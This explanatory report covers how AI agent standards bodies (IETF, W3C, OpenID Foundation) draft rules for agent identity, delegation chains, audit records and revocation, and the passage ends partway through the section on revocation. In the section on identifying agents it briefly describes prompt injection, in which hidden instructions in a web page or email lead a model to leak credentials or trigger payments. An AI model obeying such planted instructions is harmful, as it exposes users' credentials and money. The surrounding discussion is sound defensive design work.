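# Safety and civil-society participation in AI agent standards bodies

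## The standards bodies, the agent work before them and who takes part

AI agents are programs that use AI models to take actions on other systems, usually on someone's behalf, such as buying things, filing forms, changing records and calling on other agents for help. When agents do this across company boundaries, engineers need common rules for how an agent shows who it is, whom it acts for and what it may do, and for how a person can withdraw that authority. Several technical standards bodies are now drafting such rules, and most of the drafters work for companies. A much smaller number are public-interest participants, who act on behalf of users or the public rather than a firm or government. Civil-society groups have taken part in this way for decades. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, also have an obvious interest in these rules,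 but they have been involved in these bodies for a far shorter time.

### A trip, two agents and a hotel

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book three days in Lisbon for under €900. The agent buys the flights itself and hands the hotel booking to a second agent run by a travel company. The second agent asks a hotel's server to book one room for three nights and charge a specified card, and the server must either carry out the request or reject it.

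Authentication establishes which software is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that software may do what it is asking to do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026), a consultant on digital identity standards, insists on keeping the two apart, because knowing which program is calling reveals very little about whether to let it proceed. A hotel may know exactly whose agent is booking and still not know whether the traveller agreed to a €400 room. A server can also check that an agent has authority to book without learning the name of the person who gave it.

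The traveller is the principal, the person from whom that authority comes. She delegated some of it to her own agent, which delegated part of that to the travel company's agent, forming a delegation chain. Web programs commonly prove they have access by presenting an access token, a piece of data that a service can check. But the hotel cannot tell from a token issued to the first agent alone whether the second may use it, or whether the €900 limit carried over. If the second agent books a suite, somebody has to work out afterwards where the instruction went wrong (traceability). If the traveller changes her mind, she needs to withdraw the authority from both agents (revocation), perhaps for only part of the trip. Engineers from Cisco and Alibaba presented a similar case in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Their traveller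 wanted to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, an instruction that has to reach the right party several steps down the chain.

The two agents and the hotel's server may have been built by three different firms, and without shared formats each pair of firms would need its own custom connection. Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to work together. One organiser of the early discussions argued in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that conversation between a person and an agent needs little standardisation, since it can differ from product to product. Traffic between agents, or between an agent and a tool, does need standardisation because it often crosses between organisations.

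Technical choices in standards can matter a good deal to people who never hear of them. Suppose a hotel wants to recognise agents it has dealt with before. Engineers could give every agent one permanent identifier to use everywhere, which would help against fraud but would also let a hotel, an airline and a clinic compare their records and find the same customer in each. Flanagan imagines someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single service needs all of that information, but several services that see the same identifier could piece it together. Giving the agent a different identifier for each service would make the records much harder to join, but the traveller has no say in which design is adopted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy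 group that works mainly in the United States and the European Union, raised this problem with the UN's human rights office. CDT (2023) wrote that standards bodies draw their legitimacy from the consent of those they regulate, while their decisions can also affect third parties who take no part.

### The four bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the protocols that carry web pages, email and most other internet traffic. It has no members. CADE's *Internet Engineering Task Force*, a guide for civil-society organisations, explains that anyone may join a mailing list, speak at a meeting or submit an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing until a group adopts it. Participants count as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Working groups, each with a charter that fixes its subject, do the work. Before a working group exists, its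 proposers usually hold a BoF ("birds of a feather") session to test whether there is enough interest and a clear enough problem. Working groups decide by rough consensus, which means they must answer objections on their merits but do not need unanimity and do not settle questions by vote. A steering group of senior volunteers then approves each document or returns it. Approved texts appear as RFCs, the IETF's permanent document series, and companies adopt them voluntarily.

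The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is the IETF's sister organisation for longer-term questions. Its research groups are open to anyone and can also publish RFCs, but these contain findings and advice, never standards. A research group may therefore study a subject years before any company has a product that depends on the answer, and it cannot require an IETF working group to take up its findings or advice.

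The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for the web, including guidelines for making sites usable by people with disabilities. Unlike the IETF, it is a membership organisation. Companies, universities and non-profits pay to join, and their representatives make up the working groups, along with a smaller number of invited experts. The groups seek consensus, and the whole membership reviews a specification before W3C publishes it as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard.

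The OpenID Foundation has a narrower scope, maintaining protocols for digital identity. The main one is OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one service with an account they hold at another. Anyone who signs an intellectual property agreement can join the working groups that write the specifications, but only Foundation members can vote on the final text.

W3C and the OpenID Foundation also run community groups, which newcomers easily confuse with working groups. Anyone can join a W3C community group without being a W3C member. The group may write a full specification, but this becomes a W3C standard only if a working group takes it through the formal process. *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* (Tulshibagwale, South and Lombardo, 2025), written by the three co-chairs of the OpenID Foundation's AI group when it opened, explains that the Foundation's community groups convene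 people and find gaps but produce no specifications. Joining them costs nothing. A community group is therefore the easiest kind for a public-interest group with little money to join, but it is also the furthest from where people settle the binding text.

### Agent work in late 2026

Much of the IETF's work on agents builds on OAuth, a framework that lets a user give an app access to another service, such as a calendar, without handing over a password. The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October, partly to examine whether OAuth's old assumptions hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that the proposals differ widely in maturity and that discussing a proposal in the group does not make it a standard.

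WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is a working group on how running pieces of software identify themselves to one another. In July, Brian Campbell of the identity company Ping Identity said that WIMSE is for use inside a single trust domain (roughly, the systems under one organisation's control) and OAuth is for use outside it, according to the IETF's notes of the group's meeting. The group hoped to finish its format for software credentials by November. It also had a draft on the authentication and authorisation of AI agents on its IETF programme that month. When the WIMSE and OAuth groups met jointly in November, they discussed the assumptions behind the identifiers that OAuth gives to client programs. Flanagan writes that people in the field have not always been precise about the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of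 it, which matters once an agent can create other agents to do parts of a job.

Web Bot Auth, another IETF working group, is developing a cryptographic method for bots to prove their identity to the websites they visit (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). In the Lisbon case, this would help the hotel confirm that a request came from the travel company's software. It would not show whether the traveller had approved the room.

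Two newer efforts had reached the BoF stage. The first, agentproto, concerns how agents keep shared context while working together across organisations. At its session in Vienna in July 2026, participants in a non-binding show of hands favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but opposed the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The chairs took the charter back to the mailing list for revision. The second, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), met in San Francisco in November to discuss records of what agents did and on whose authority. The IETF agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and gave its longest slot, half an hour, to open discussion of scope and charter.

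The efforts overlap a good deal. The IETF had already held a session in March 2026 to list the competing ones, including those at W3C and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. The Linux Foundation hosts MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. The chairs in Vienna acknowledged on their IETF slides that they could coordinate with this outside work but could not direct it.

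W3C's most finished piece of work here is the verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about someone or something that a third party can check. W3C published version 2.0 of its data model as a Recommendation in May 2025. It was not designed around agents, but the traveller's agent could carry a signed statement that she allowed a hotel booking up to a certain price. W3C's community groups do the work aimed specifically at agents. In late 2025 the AI Agent Protocol Community Group was discussing how agents from different organisations might trust each other, and Chang (2025) reported that it was considering methods from the OpenID Foundation. Chang also noted that by December the group had a draft specification under review and regarded mutual authentication, in which each agent checks the other, as essential. The draft is not on W3C's standards track because it is a community group's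 text.

The co-chairs of the OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity management announced its opening in June 2025. The group collects use cases, seeks agreement on terms and passes any gaps it finds to groups that can write protocols. Its own charter, in the Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*, puts writing protocols out of scope. One of the three founding co-chairs was affiliated with Stanford University and also held a company post. The Foundation now lists two chairs, one from the security firm CrowdStrike and one from Amazon's cloud division.

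### Who takes part

Several civil-society organisations know these bodies well. CDT had joined W3C by 1997 and attended its first IETF meeting in 2001. In 2023, CDT and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, published a guide to the IETF for public-interest advocates. The Internet Society's *IETF Ornithology*, a guide for policy observers, recommends ARTICLE 19's overview of the working groups whose subjects touch on human rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, belonged to W3C until it resigned in 2017. Daniel Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), takes part in the IETF's engineering work. People from such organisations and from universities coordinate through an informal network called the Public Interest Technology Group. CDT calls civil society a small but important minority in standards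 bodies.

Their experience does not mean that they are working on agents. The best single piece of evidence is the IETF's attendance list for the agentproto session in Vienna, which has 368 names. Nobody on it gave CDT, ARTICLE 19, EFF or the ACLU as an affiliation. Gillmor did attend the July meeting, but the IETF list that shows it is for a session on email. Other public-interest bodies were there:

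- The IO Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, with four people;
- the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, with two, one of them Alissa Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021;
- the Internet Society and its Nigerian chapter, with one each;
- the South West Grid for Learning, a British online-safety charity, with two;
- Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, with one.

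That makes eleven people. About thirty listed Huawei as their affiliation and nearly twenty listed Cisco. Britain's government departments, cybersecurity agency and communications regulator together accounted for six.

No recognisable AI safety organisation appears on the list. Two people gave Anthropic as their affiliation and one, Nick Steele, gave OpenAI. Steele was also due to present a use case at the AUDIT session in November. The list does not show whether these three people work on safety or on products. Many attendees left their affiliation blank, and a member of the Public Interest Technology Group would normally appear under an employer's name or none. The list also covers only one session of one meeting, so CDT or a safety researcher could be active on a mailing list or in the OAuth group without appearing on it.

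Attending is in any case a weak form of participation. The draft minutes from Vienna, which a co-chair compiled with an AI tool and in which names are provisional, record dozens of interventions and attribute none to the eleven. Other participants still raised questions of public interest. Altanai Bisht of Cisco Meraki objected that the charter put the security of agents' behaviour entirely out of scope, and wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin was concerned that the authorisation data passing between agents would be very complicated and that nobody had yet shown how to handle it safely. Naveed Ihsanullah of the domain-name company Identity Digital asked how anyone would find the party responsible for an agent after its credentials had expired. Company engineers and academics can evidently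 raise such points without a civil-society group in the room, but the minutes of a two-hour meeting cannot show whether they would keep pressing them against their own employer's commercial interest.

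## How a proposal about AI agents becomes a standard

An IETF proposal starts as a draft with one or two names on it. If a working group adopts the draft, it revises it, asks for final comments and sends it to the steering group, which may approve it as an RFC. If a proposal fits no existing group, its supporters must first get a new one chartered, which takes longer. Outsiders can comment at nearly every stage, but late objections can change much less because more people have already built on the choices in dispute.

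### Drafts and mailing lists

In early July 2026 the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed twelve related documents, although no working group existed. Posting an Internet-Draft requires only the time to write it, and nobody has to read it.

The draft on agent authentication did attract interest. In January, Kasselman and Lombardo explored how existing standards such as OAuth could cover traffic between agents without any new protocol (*Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, 2026). By March, two more authors had joined them, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) widened the subject to AI agents in general. The group announced the new draft on the OAuth and WIMSE mailing lists and a general list on agent protocols, and asked for comments. By July the draft had six authors, including Nick Steele of OpenAI.

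At this stage the authors control the text, and they can accept a suggestion the same day or ignore it without asking anyone. An outsider can write to the list, send the authors a paragraph or offer to become a co-author. But the draft's central choice, to reuse existing standards and invent nothing, was in the January text and was still there in July. Someone who believed that agents needed a new kind of credential would have had to persuade the two authors in the first few weeks or write a rival draft.

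### Side meetings and BoF sessions

People who want a new working group often begin with a side meeting, an informal gathering during an IETF week that has no power to make decisions. Agentproto grew out of a side meeting in Montreal in late 2025 and a "strawman" charter, a rough text for others to criticise. Jonathan Rosenberg and Cullen Jennings led the early work. Another side meeting, in March 2026, covered agent security. It fitted five presentations into an hour and a quarter, with about 40 people in the room and 60 online, according to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. A newcomer can ask to present at a side meeting.

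Plans can change a lot at this point. Dave Raggett of W3C reported in January 2026 that the organisers wanted three deliverables: a framework document, a protocol for sessions between agents or between agents and tools, and a protocol for collaboration between agents on tasks. In July, before the IETF had taken any formal decision about the group, the chairs' slides for the BoF described the scope as sessions and a framework, without the collaboration protocol.

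A BoF needs approval from the IETF's leadership, and the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page warns that requests must come well in advance. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco posted the agentproto request on 17 May, revised it twice and had approval by 11 June, as the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) shows. The session followed on 23 July. The chairs told the room that its job was to decide whether to charter a group and that protocol design would have to wait. They then took eight non-binding shows of hands, which the IETF minutes record in full:

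| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
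| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants backed the charter by three to one but rejected its scope by more than three to one, probably because many wanted a group and expected to fix the charter afterwards. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, also cautioned that a scope could be correct without being complete, so some of the 124 who rejected the scope may only have wanted additions.

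Several speakers wanted additions to the charter. Pamela Dingle of Microsoft said that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially when the agent is no longer available, and suggested that revocation might be missing from the charter. Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether anyone would specify a durable record of who owns an agent, since the charter gave auditability as a reason for the work but left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials last only while a program runs. Altanai Bisht had opposed the exclusion of "AI agent behavioral security". Krishnan said he expected OAuth, not this group, to settle what an agent is authorised to do and how to communicate the policy.

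Other critics wanted the group to do less. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for others to produce a proof of concept. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest useful set of new building blocks. Ted Hardie proposed rewriting the charter around how context passes between parties, and Rosenberg, whose early work had led to the session, said this framing helped. The vote against the scope is therefore weak evidence that people wanted to add revocation or ownership. A public-interest participant who asks for either is competing with experienced engineers who think the charter is already too large.

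The area director, the steering-group member responsible for the proposal, confirmed the effort would get a new mailing list. One of the chairs said anyone could submit edits to the charter, and someone from the MCP project had already done so. The chairs of the November session on AUDIT still counted agentproto as related work, but it is unclear whether a revised charter has gone to the steering group.

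### Why charter scope is the cheapest place to intervene

When a charter is ready, the steering group publishes it and invites comments from anyone before making a decision. The IETF's *WG Review* notice for a proposed group called Authenticated Transfer gave an email address for comments and a deadline of 23 February 2026. People could reply without an employer's backing or any previous involvement in the IETF.

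A charter is short and no product depends on it yet, so changing it may take only a single sentence, such as a requirement that the group specify how a principal withdraws authority from an agent that cannot be reached. If that sentence is included, later participants can cite it whenever the group neglects the issue. If the charter excludes the subject, chairs can stop discussion of it however good the argument is, and supporters have to seek a new charter or take their case elsewhere.

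Even if a group's charter includes a subject, the group may do the work badly or never finish it. Krishnan's answer that OAuth would handle authorisation policy also carries a risk, because when one group sends a subject to another, neither may take it up. Anyone who gets that answer has to follow the subject into the second group and check that its charter covers it, which roughly doubles the work.

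### AUDIT: a request declined and a session held

In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a working group. Kühlewind wrote that existing logs and authorisation systems each record part of what happens, but that when several organisations are involved, there is no common way to connect a user's intent to the delegation chain and the resulting actions. The group would define a format for audit records and a way to pass audit information along with requests. She expected about 100 people to attend and set aside 45 minutes to go through the charter.

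Comments on the draft charter came in before any session was held. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who saw the draft on the WIMSE list, sent one email suggesting that it add guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or other methods outside OAuth. Anyone who can trace such a chain only through its OAuth steps could lose track of the principal partway through.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July and gave no reason in the document's public history. Overlap with other work may have counted against it, because Kühlewind's form listed six existing efforts that it touched, including OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth. AUDIT still got its BoF in San Francisco in November. The agenda included privacy and scope in the architecture talk and allotted five minutes each to use cases from end users, cloud administration and the auditing of audio and text. The delay gave privacy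 advocates who had missed the proposal in May four more months to read the charter and suggest changes.

The outcome in San Francisco is not yet clear. Flanagan, writing on 1 December, listed AUDIT among the sessions on identifying agents but reported no decision on a working group. She also connected traceability to liability, since a record of who was involved and what authority they had would help determine who is liable for an agent's mistake.

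### Adoption by a working group

The authentication draft needed no BoF because the WIMSE working group already existed. In July Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of the draft's authors, presented it to the group and asked for adoption. Chairs normally check whether the group supports adoption with a call on the mailing list. After adoption, the group controls the text, and the authors become editors who have to write down what the group agrees on.

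Most speakers were in favour, according to the IETF notes of the meeting. Steele, a co-author of the draft, said OpenAI was very interested. Arndt Schwenkschuster supported the draft but wanted clear definitions. One participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether agents could be separated from workloads, the running software that WIMSE was set up to identify. Later in the meeting, Dingle said she did not believe that all agents are workloads. This matters for traceability because identifying a running program is a different task from identifying whoever is responsible for it.

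The chair promised a call for adoption, and by 9 September, about eight months after the first two-author text, WIMSE had adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group adopted it despite the objection about definitions, which is how rough consensus is supposed to work when a group thinks it can fix a problem later. An outsider who replies to an adoption call is unlikely to defeat a draft with this much support, but can ask the group to record a problem that the editors must then deal with. Adoption does not make the draft a standard. The March version was labelled informational, so the finished document might only advise people on how to use other standards.

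### Last call and the steering group

When a working group thinks a document is nearly finished, its chairs issue a working-group last call and ask for remaining objections. WIMSE's own credential format had reached this stage by July. Brian Campbell told the chairs that it had received a lot of feedback, but that the feedback concerned details and required cleanup rather than a fresh start.

The same meeting also discussed a method for signing web requests and responses. Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could remove a signature that was optional. Yaron Sheffer, who was presenting the document, answered that this was a matter for whoever deployed the system. The chairs moved on to planning the last call, which the group was discussing on its mailing list by early September. Hoyland's question was about whether the protection should be compulsory, a choice that is much easier for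 a group to make at the start.

By this stage, other work also depends on the document. The maintainers of SPIFFE, a widely used system for identifying software, had already adopted WIMSE's credential format, and an OAuth document also used it. One participant urged WIMSE to finish because agentproto was supposed to reuse much of its work. Reopening the design would have delayed all three. Someone who objects late therefore has to show a serious flaw, whereas a better idea may be enough in the first months.

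Late review is still useful for finding mistakes, but few people do it. Only about four people at the July meeting offered to read the signature document, and a chair said another draft needed more reviewers. A safety researcher with the right technical knowledge could become one of a document's main reviewers by volunteering.

When a working group finishes a draft, the whole IETF can comment on it during a last call, and then the steering group, known as the IESG, reviews it. A single IESG member can hold up a document. In October 2025, one draft on keeping clocks synchronised was waiting on points raised by Roman Danyliw, and a second draft was waiting on Mohamed Boucadair (IESG, 2025). Outsiders can send comments to the IESG, and persuading one member that a document has a security hole may have more effect than sending dozens of messages of general concern. The usual result is a correction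 or a clearer warning. People who think the IESG made a wrong decision can appeal. After the IESG approves a document, editors prepare it for publication as an RFC, and from then on substantive changes generally require a new document.

### The W3C and OpenID Foundation routes

At W3C, agent proposals usually begin in a community group. In April 2026 the credentials community group saw a demonstration of MCPI, a proposed way to add identity, delegation and accountability to MCP. The group also discussed which standards bodies MCPI's developers might work with, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). W3C's paying members review the charters of the working groups that could turn such a proposal into a standard, so a non-member who wants to change a working group's scope has to persuade the staff or a member. The public can comment on drafts, and W3C asks its groups to seek separate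 reviews of privacy, security and accessibility. These reviews give privacy specialists a regular chance to comment, later in the process than the IETF's charter stage. W3C must also answer formal objections before a specification can advance.

Only members of the OpenID Foundation vote on the final text, so non-members can influence it only during drafting. The Foundation's community group on AI identity doesn't draft protocols, but it can publish analysis, which governments read.

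### Government consultations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards and measurement, asked industry, academics and security researchers for advice on securing AI agents, to help shape future government guidance. In March 2026 a subgroup of the OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity replied (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). It argued that the most urgent risks come from failures of trust, because services often cannot check who authorised an agent or on whose behalf it acts. Many deployments rely on manually maintained access lists and unsigned credentials, which fail when agents work across several organisations.

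The subgroup asked NIST to avoid prescriptive mandates, arguing that teams cut corners when security rules are too burdensome. It wanted guidance that points organisations towards emerging standards, such as workload identity federation, which lets software use an identity from one system to gain access to another. Four months later, WIMSE's chairs said the group was not yet working on federation, and one noted that the three existing implementations differed.

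If NIST recommends a technique at this stage, it may increase demand for a standard before engineers have agreed what should be in it. A public-interest group can take part in a consultation by sending one written reply, without travelling. The reply can also challenge a standards body's position, for instance by asking NIST to require a working means of revocation where the OpenID subgroup preferred flexible guidance. NIST does not control what the IETF writes, so a group that persuades NIST would still need someone to propose the mechanism in OAuth or WIMSE.

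## Tracing, limiting and revoking an agent's authority

Suppose a user lets her agent spend $800 on a trip, and the agent passes $300 of that to a second agent that books hotels. For her safety, every charge must be traceable to her, the hotel agent must never have more authority than the first agent could give it, and both must lose their access quickly if she cancels the trip.

Three documents cover most of this topic. The first is the July text of the WIMSE draft on agent authentication, by Kasselman and colleagues. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the design behind the AUDIT proposal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, is a non-binding analysis that surveys the same problems.

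IETF documents put some words in capitals to give them fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice to the developer. Much of the safety value of the WIMSE text depends on which of these words it uses. The document is also intended to be informational, so even a MUST binds only those who decide to follow it.

### Identifying the agent

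Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that calls a language model repeatedly until the job is done. Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a string unique within its trust domain. A hotel agent's identifier might be spiffe://travel.example/hotel-agent, in SPIFFE format.

Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When the agent makes a request, it can sign a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the credential. A thief who steals the credential but not the key cannot produce a valid proof. Credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The paper advises against static API keys, which are effectively long-lived passwords for programs.

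They also forbid giving the language model any access to credentials, because an attacker could use instructions hidden in a web page or email to trick the model into disclosing those credentials (prompt injection). This protects against theft but much less against misuse, since a manipulated model can still trigger a payment through the surrounding software, which holds a valid credential.

The basic approach works in practice. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, reports that the company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. But this is weak evidence that the approach would work for agents that cross company boundaries. South points out that SPIFFE relies on knowing and controlling the infrastructure the software runs on, and a hotel cannot inspect a travel company's servers.

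Kasselman and colleagues connect the agent to its principal by putting the agent's identifier in one field of the access token, `client_id`, and the user's in another, `sub` (for "subject"). Services must use both when deciding whether to allow a request. South argues that this should replace the common practice of letting an agent act as if it were the user, which makes the two indistinguishable in a service's logs.

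The agent's identifier doesn't show which person or company is responsible for the agent. *AI Identity* describes the work of the Non-Human Identity Management Group, which wants a registry that records an owner for every identity. Kasselman and colleagues do not require such a registry, so Naveed Ihsanullah's question from Vienna remains open.

### Token exchange and earlier agents

The hotel agent needs its own token, and the usual way to get one is token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) standardised this method. A program sends its existing token to an authorisation server and can also name the service it needs to use. The server checks the request against its own policy and returns a new token for that service.

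The program may also send a second token that identifies the party who will act. Without it, the server can issue only an impersonation token, and the agent then looks exactly like the user. With it, the server can issue a token that identifies both, although Jones and colleagues leave that to the server's discretion. The new token records the acting party in a field called `act`, and each later exchange can wrap the previous `act` inside a new one. By the time a request reaches the hotel, the relevant part of the token might look like this:

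```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "hotel.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "personal-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the innermost identifies the one that acted earliest. Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor in access decisions. Earlier actors are listed for information only, which helps an investigator afterwards but gives the service no standard way to block a request because of one of them. For example, if the hotel learns that someone has hijacked the traveller's personal agent, it can see that agent in the token but cannot refuse the request on that ground and still comply with the standard. The authorisation server could refuse to issue the token, if it found out in time.

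The hotel also has no standard way to check that the history is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for preserving and validating that history. They differ partly in how much each party discloses, from the whole chain to only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types or to classify the actor's type. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that current mechanisms assume a single trust domain and a small number of steps. Engineers working on separate proposals therefore identified much the same gap within a few months. All three proposals were individual drafts without a working group's backing.

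Kasselman and colleagues recommend token exchange in several places, but their July text does not mention the `act` claim. A developer could follow the whole text and still produce tokens that identify the user and the last agent but none of the agents in between.

### Audit records

A token shows what authority an agent had, and an investigator also needs to know what the agent did with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each participant to record its own part, with a shared trace identifier to connect the records. They propose four types:

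- Interaction records, for prompts, approvals and refusals;
- delegation records, for authority that one party gives another;
- action records, for what happened at the service;
- authorisation transition records, for changes in permission over time.

In the hotel case, the user's app would record her $800 instruction, and her personal agent would record that it passed on a $300 limit to the hotel agent. If the hotel's server then recorded a $450 charge, an auditor could see that the personal agent had passed on the right limit, so either the hotel agent was at fault or the server accepted too large a charge. If the delegation record showed a $450 limit instead, the auditor would suspect the personal agent. A transition record would show whether the user had raised the limit in the meantime.

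This works only if the records are accurate. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should trust the agent, and they offer two safeguards. Attestation provides evidence of what software the agent was running when it produced a record. A transparency log is an append-only register, so nobody can later deny that a registered record existed. But an auditing system may use "either, both, or neither", and each agent may keep its own store of records and send copies to the agents it deals with. Elsewhere, Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an independent auditing service. A public-interest participant could ask them to resolve this by requiring an independent service for payments and other consequential actions.

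The architecture's examples also need work. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that a human user is the `sub` of any token issued for a task, which matches the WIMSE text, but their sample token has the agent as the `sub`. They label the samples as placeholders, but if two companies filled in this field differently, they would attribute the same action to different parties. An outsider could report this inconsistency in a short email.

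The WIMSE text also requires tamper-evident audit logs. At a minimum, they must record the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the action and decision, the time, an identifier for matching records, any risk assessment and any revocation. The list does not include intermediate agents, though operators SHOULD be able to reconstruct the whole chain. A developer must therefore make an action traceable to the user, but has some freedom not to make it traceable through every agent.

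Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. They also acknowledge that it creates detailed records of people's requests, which is a serious drawback for privacy.

### Keeping delegated authority from growing

OAuth limits a token mainly through its scope, a list of permissions such as "read" or "pay". A program can request a narrower scope when it exchanges one token for another. Jones and colleagues suggest using scope to reduce abuse, but they do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. In one of their examples, the new token keeps all three of the old token's permissions, for orders, profile and history.

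They also warn that when one token covers several services, each permission can apply to all of them. Suppose an agent needs to read fares at an airline and pay a hotel. If it requests a single token with "read" and "pay" for both companies, it gets four rights when it needs two, and one of the extra rights lets it pay the airline.

A permission like "pay" doesn't include an amount, so the $300 limit has to be set somewhere else. One option in the WIMSE text is a transaction token, which fixes details such as the amount and cannot be used for a different transaction. It is mainly for calls between parts of one service. South describes another option, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a statement of her instructions and later approves a particular purchase. If she authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate that approval itself, provided her conditions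 are met exactly.

South describes two ways to narrow authority at each step of delegation. In the online method, the agent asks an authorisation server for a token with narrower permissions. The server can enforce its policy and stop issuing tokens after a revocation, but every delegation has to wait for the server. In the offline method, an agent adds a restriction to its own token without contacting anyone.

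Macaroons, a token format that South gives as an example of the offline method, do this with a chain of keyed hashes. The issuer has a secret key k and computes h₀ = H(k, token identifier), where H is a keyed hash function. It then adds the user's limit:

h₁ = H(h₀, "at most $800")

The personal agent receives h₁ and adds its own restriction:

h₂ = H(h₁, "at most $300")

It passes the two restrictions and h₂ to the hotel agent. A service that shares the secret key can recompute the sequence and enforce both limits, so the lower one applies. The hotel agent cannot remove the $300 limit because doing so requires h₁, which it never received.

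Even this doesn't protect the user's $800. If the personal agent keeps an $800 token after passing on $300, the two agents can spend $1,100 between them, although neither token exceeds its parent. The personal agent could also create three $300 tokens for three sub-agents, which could then spend $900. To keep the total within a limit L, the agent's own spending S and the amounts it delegates must satisfy:

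S + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ ≤ L

If L is $800 and the personal agent delegates $300, it may spend at most $500 itself. A party such as the authorisation server, a payment company or the user's bank has to keep the running total, because a hotel cannot tell from a valid $300 token whether another hotel accepted it a minute earlier.

Kasselman and colleagues have no rule of this kind, and they do not require a child token to be narrower than its parent. They write that agents SHOULD request the minimum scope for a task and that services SHOULD use narrower tokens when they pass authority on. They do not cover how to turn a request such as "book me a cheap hotel" into permissions. They are stricter about raising a limit. If the hotel agent needs $400, a click on "approve" in its own window does not count as authorisation, and the authorisation server must issue a new grant. The server can send a request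 to the user's phone, although they note that a way to do this halfway through a task may still need to be designed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a sub-agent as receiving narrower authority, but their system checks this only afterward. In their sample records, an agent with permission to write to a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email. The agent may hold an email permission in another token, but the delegation record doesn't reference it. An auditor could not tell from these records whether the sub-agent had received more authority than the agent held.

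In early September, according to the IETF's mailing-list archive (2026), Rafael Asor announced a second version of an individual draft on "verifiable attenuated delegation" for chains of AI agents, with test data for checking that separate implementations agree. Sangam Das started a discussion on tying OAuth authorisation to the specific arguments of a tool call, such as the amount in a call to a payment tool.

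Strict limits burden users with approval requests. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who asks an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which could lead to hundreds of operations in seconds. Nobody can consider that many requests, and people who receive too many start approving them without reading. South's alternatives include setting a budget in advance and asking for approval only when a request looks unusual. The running total then matters more, because the user no longer sees each payment.

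### How long authority survives revocation

Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. This makes checking fast, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires unless it receives notice of the revocation.

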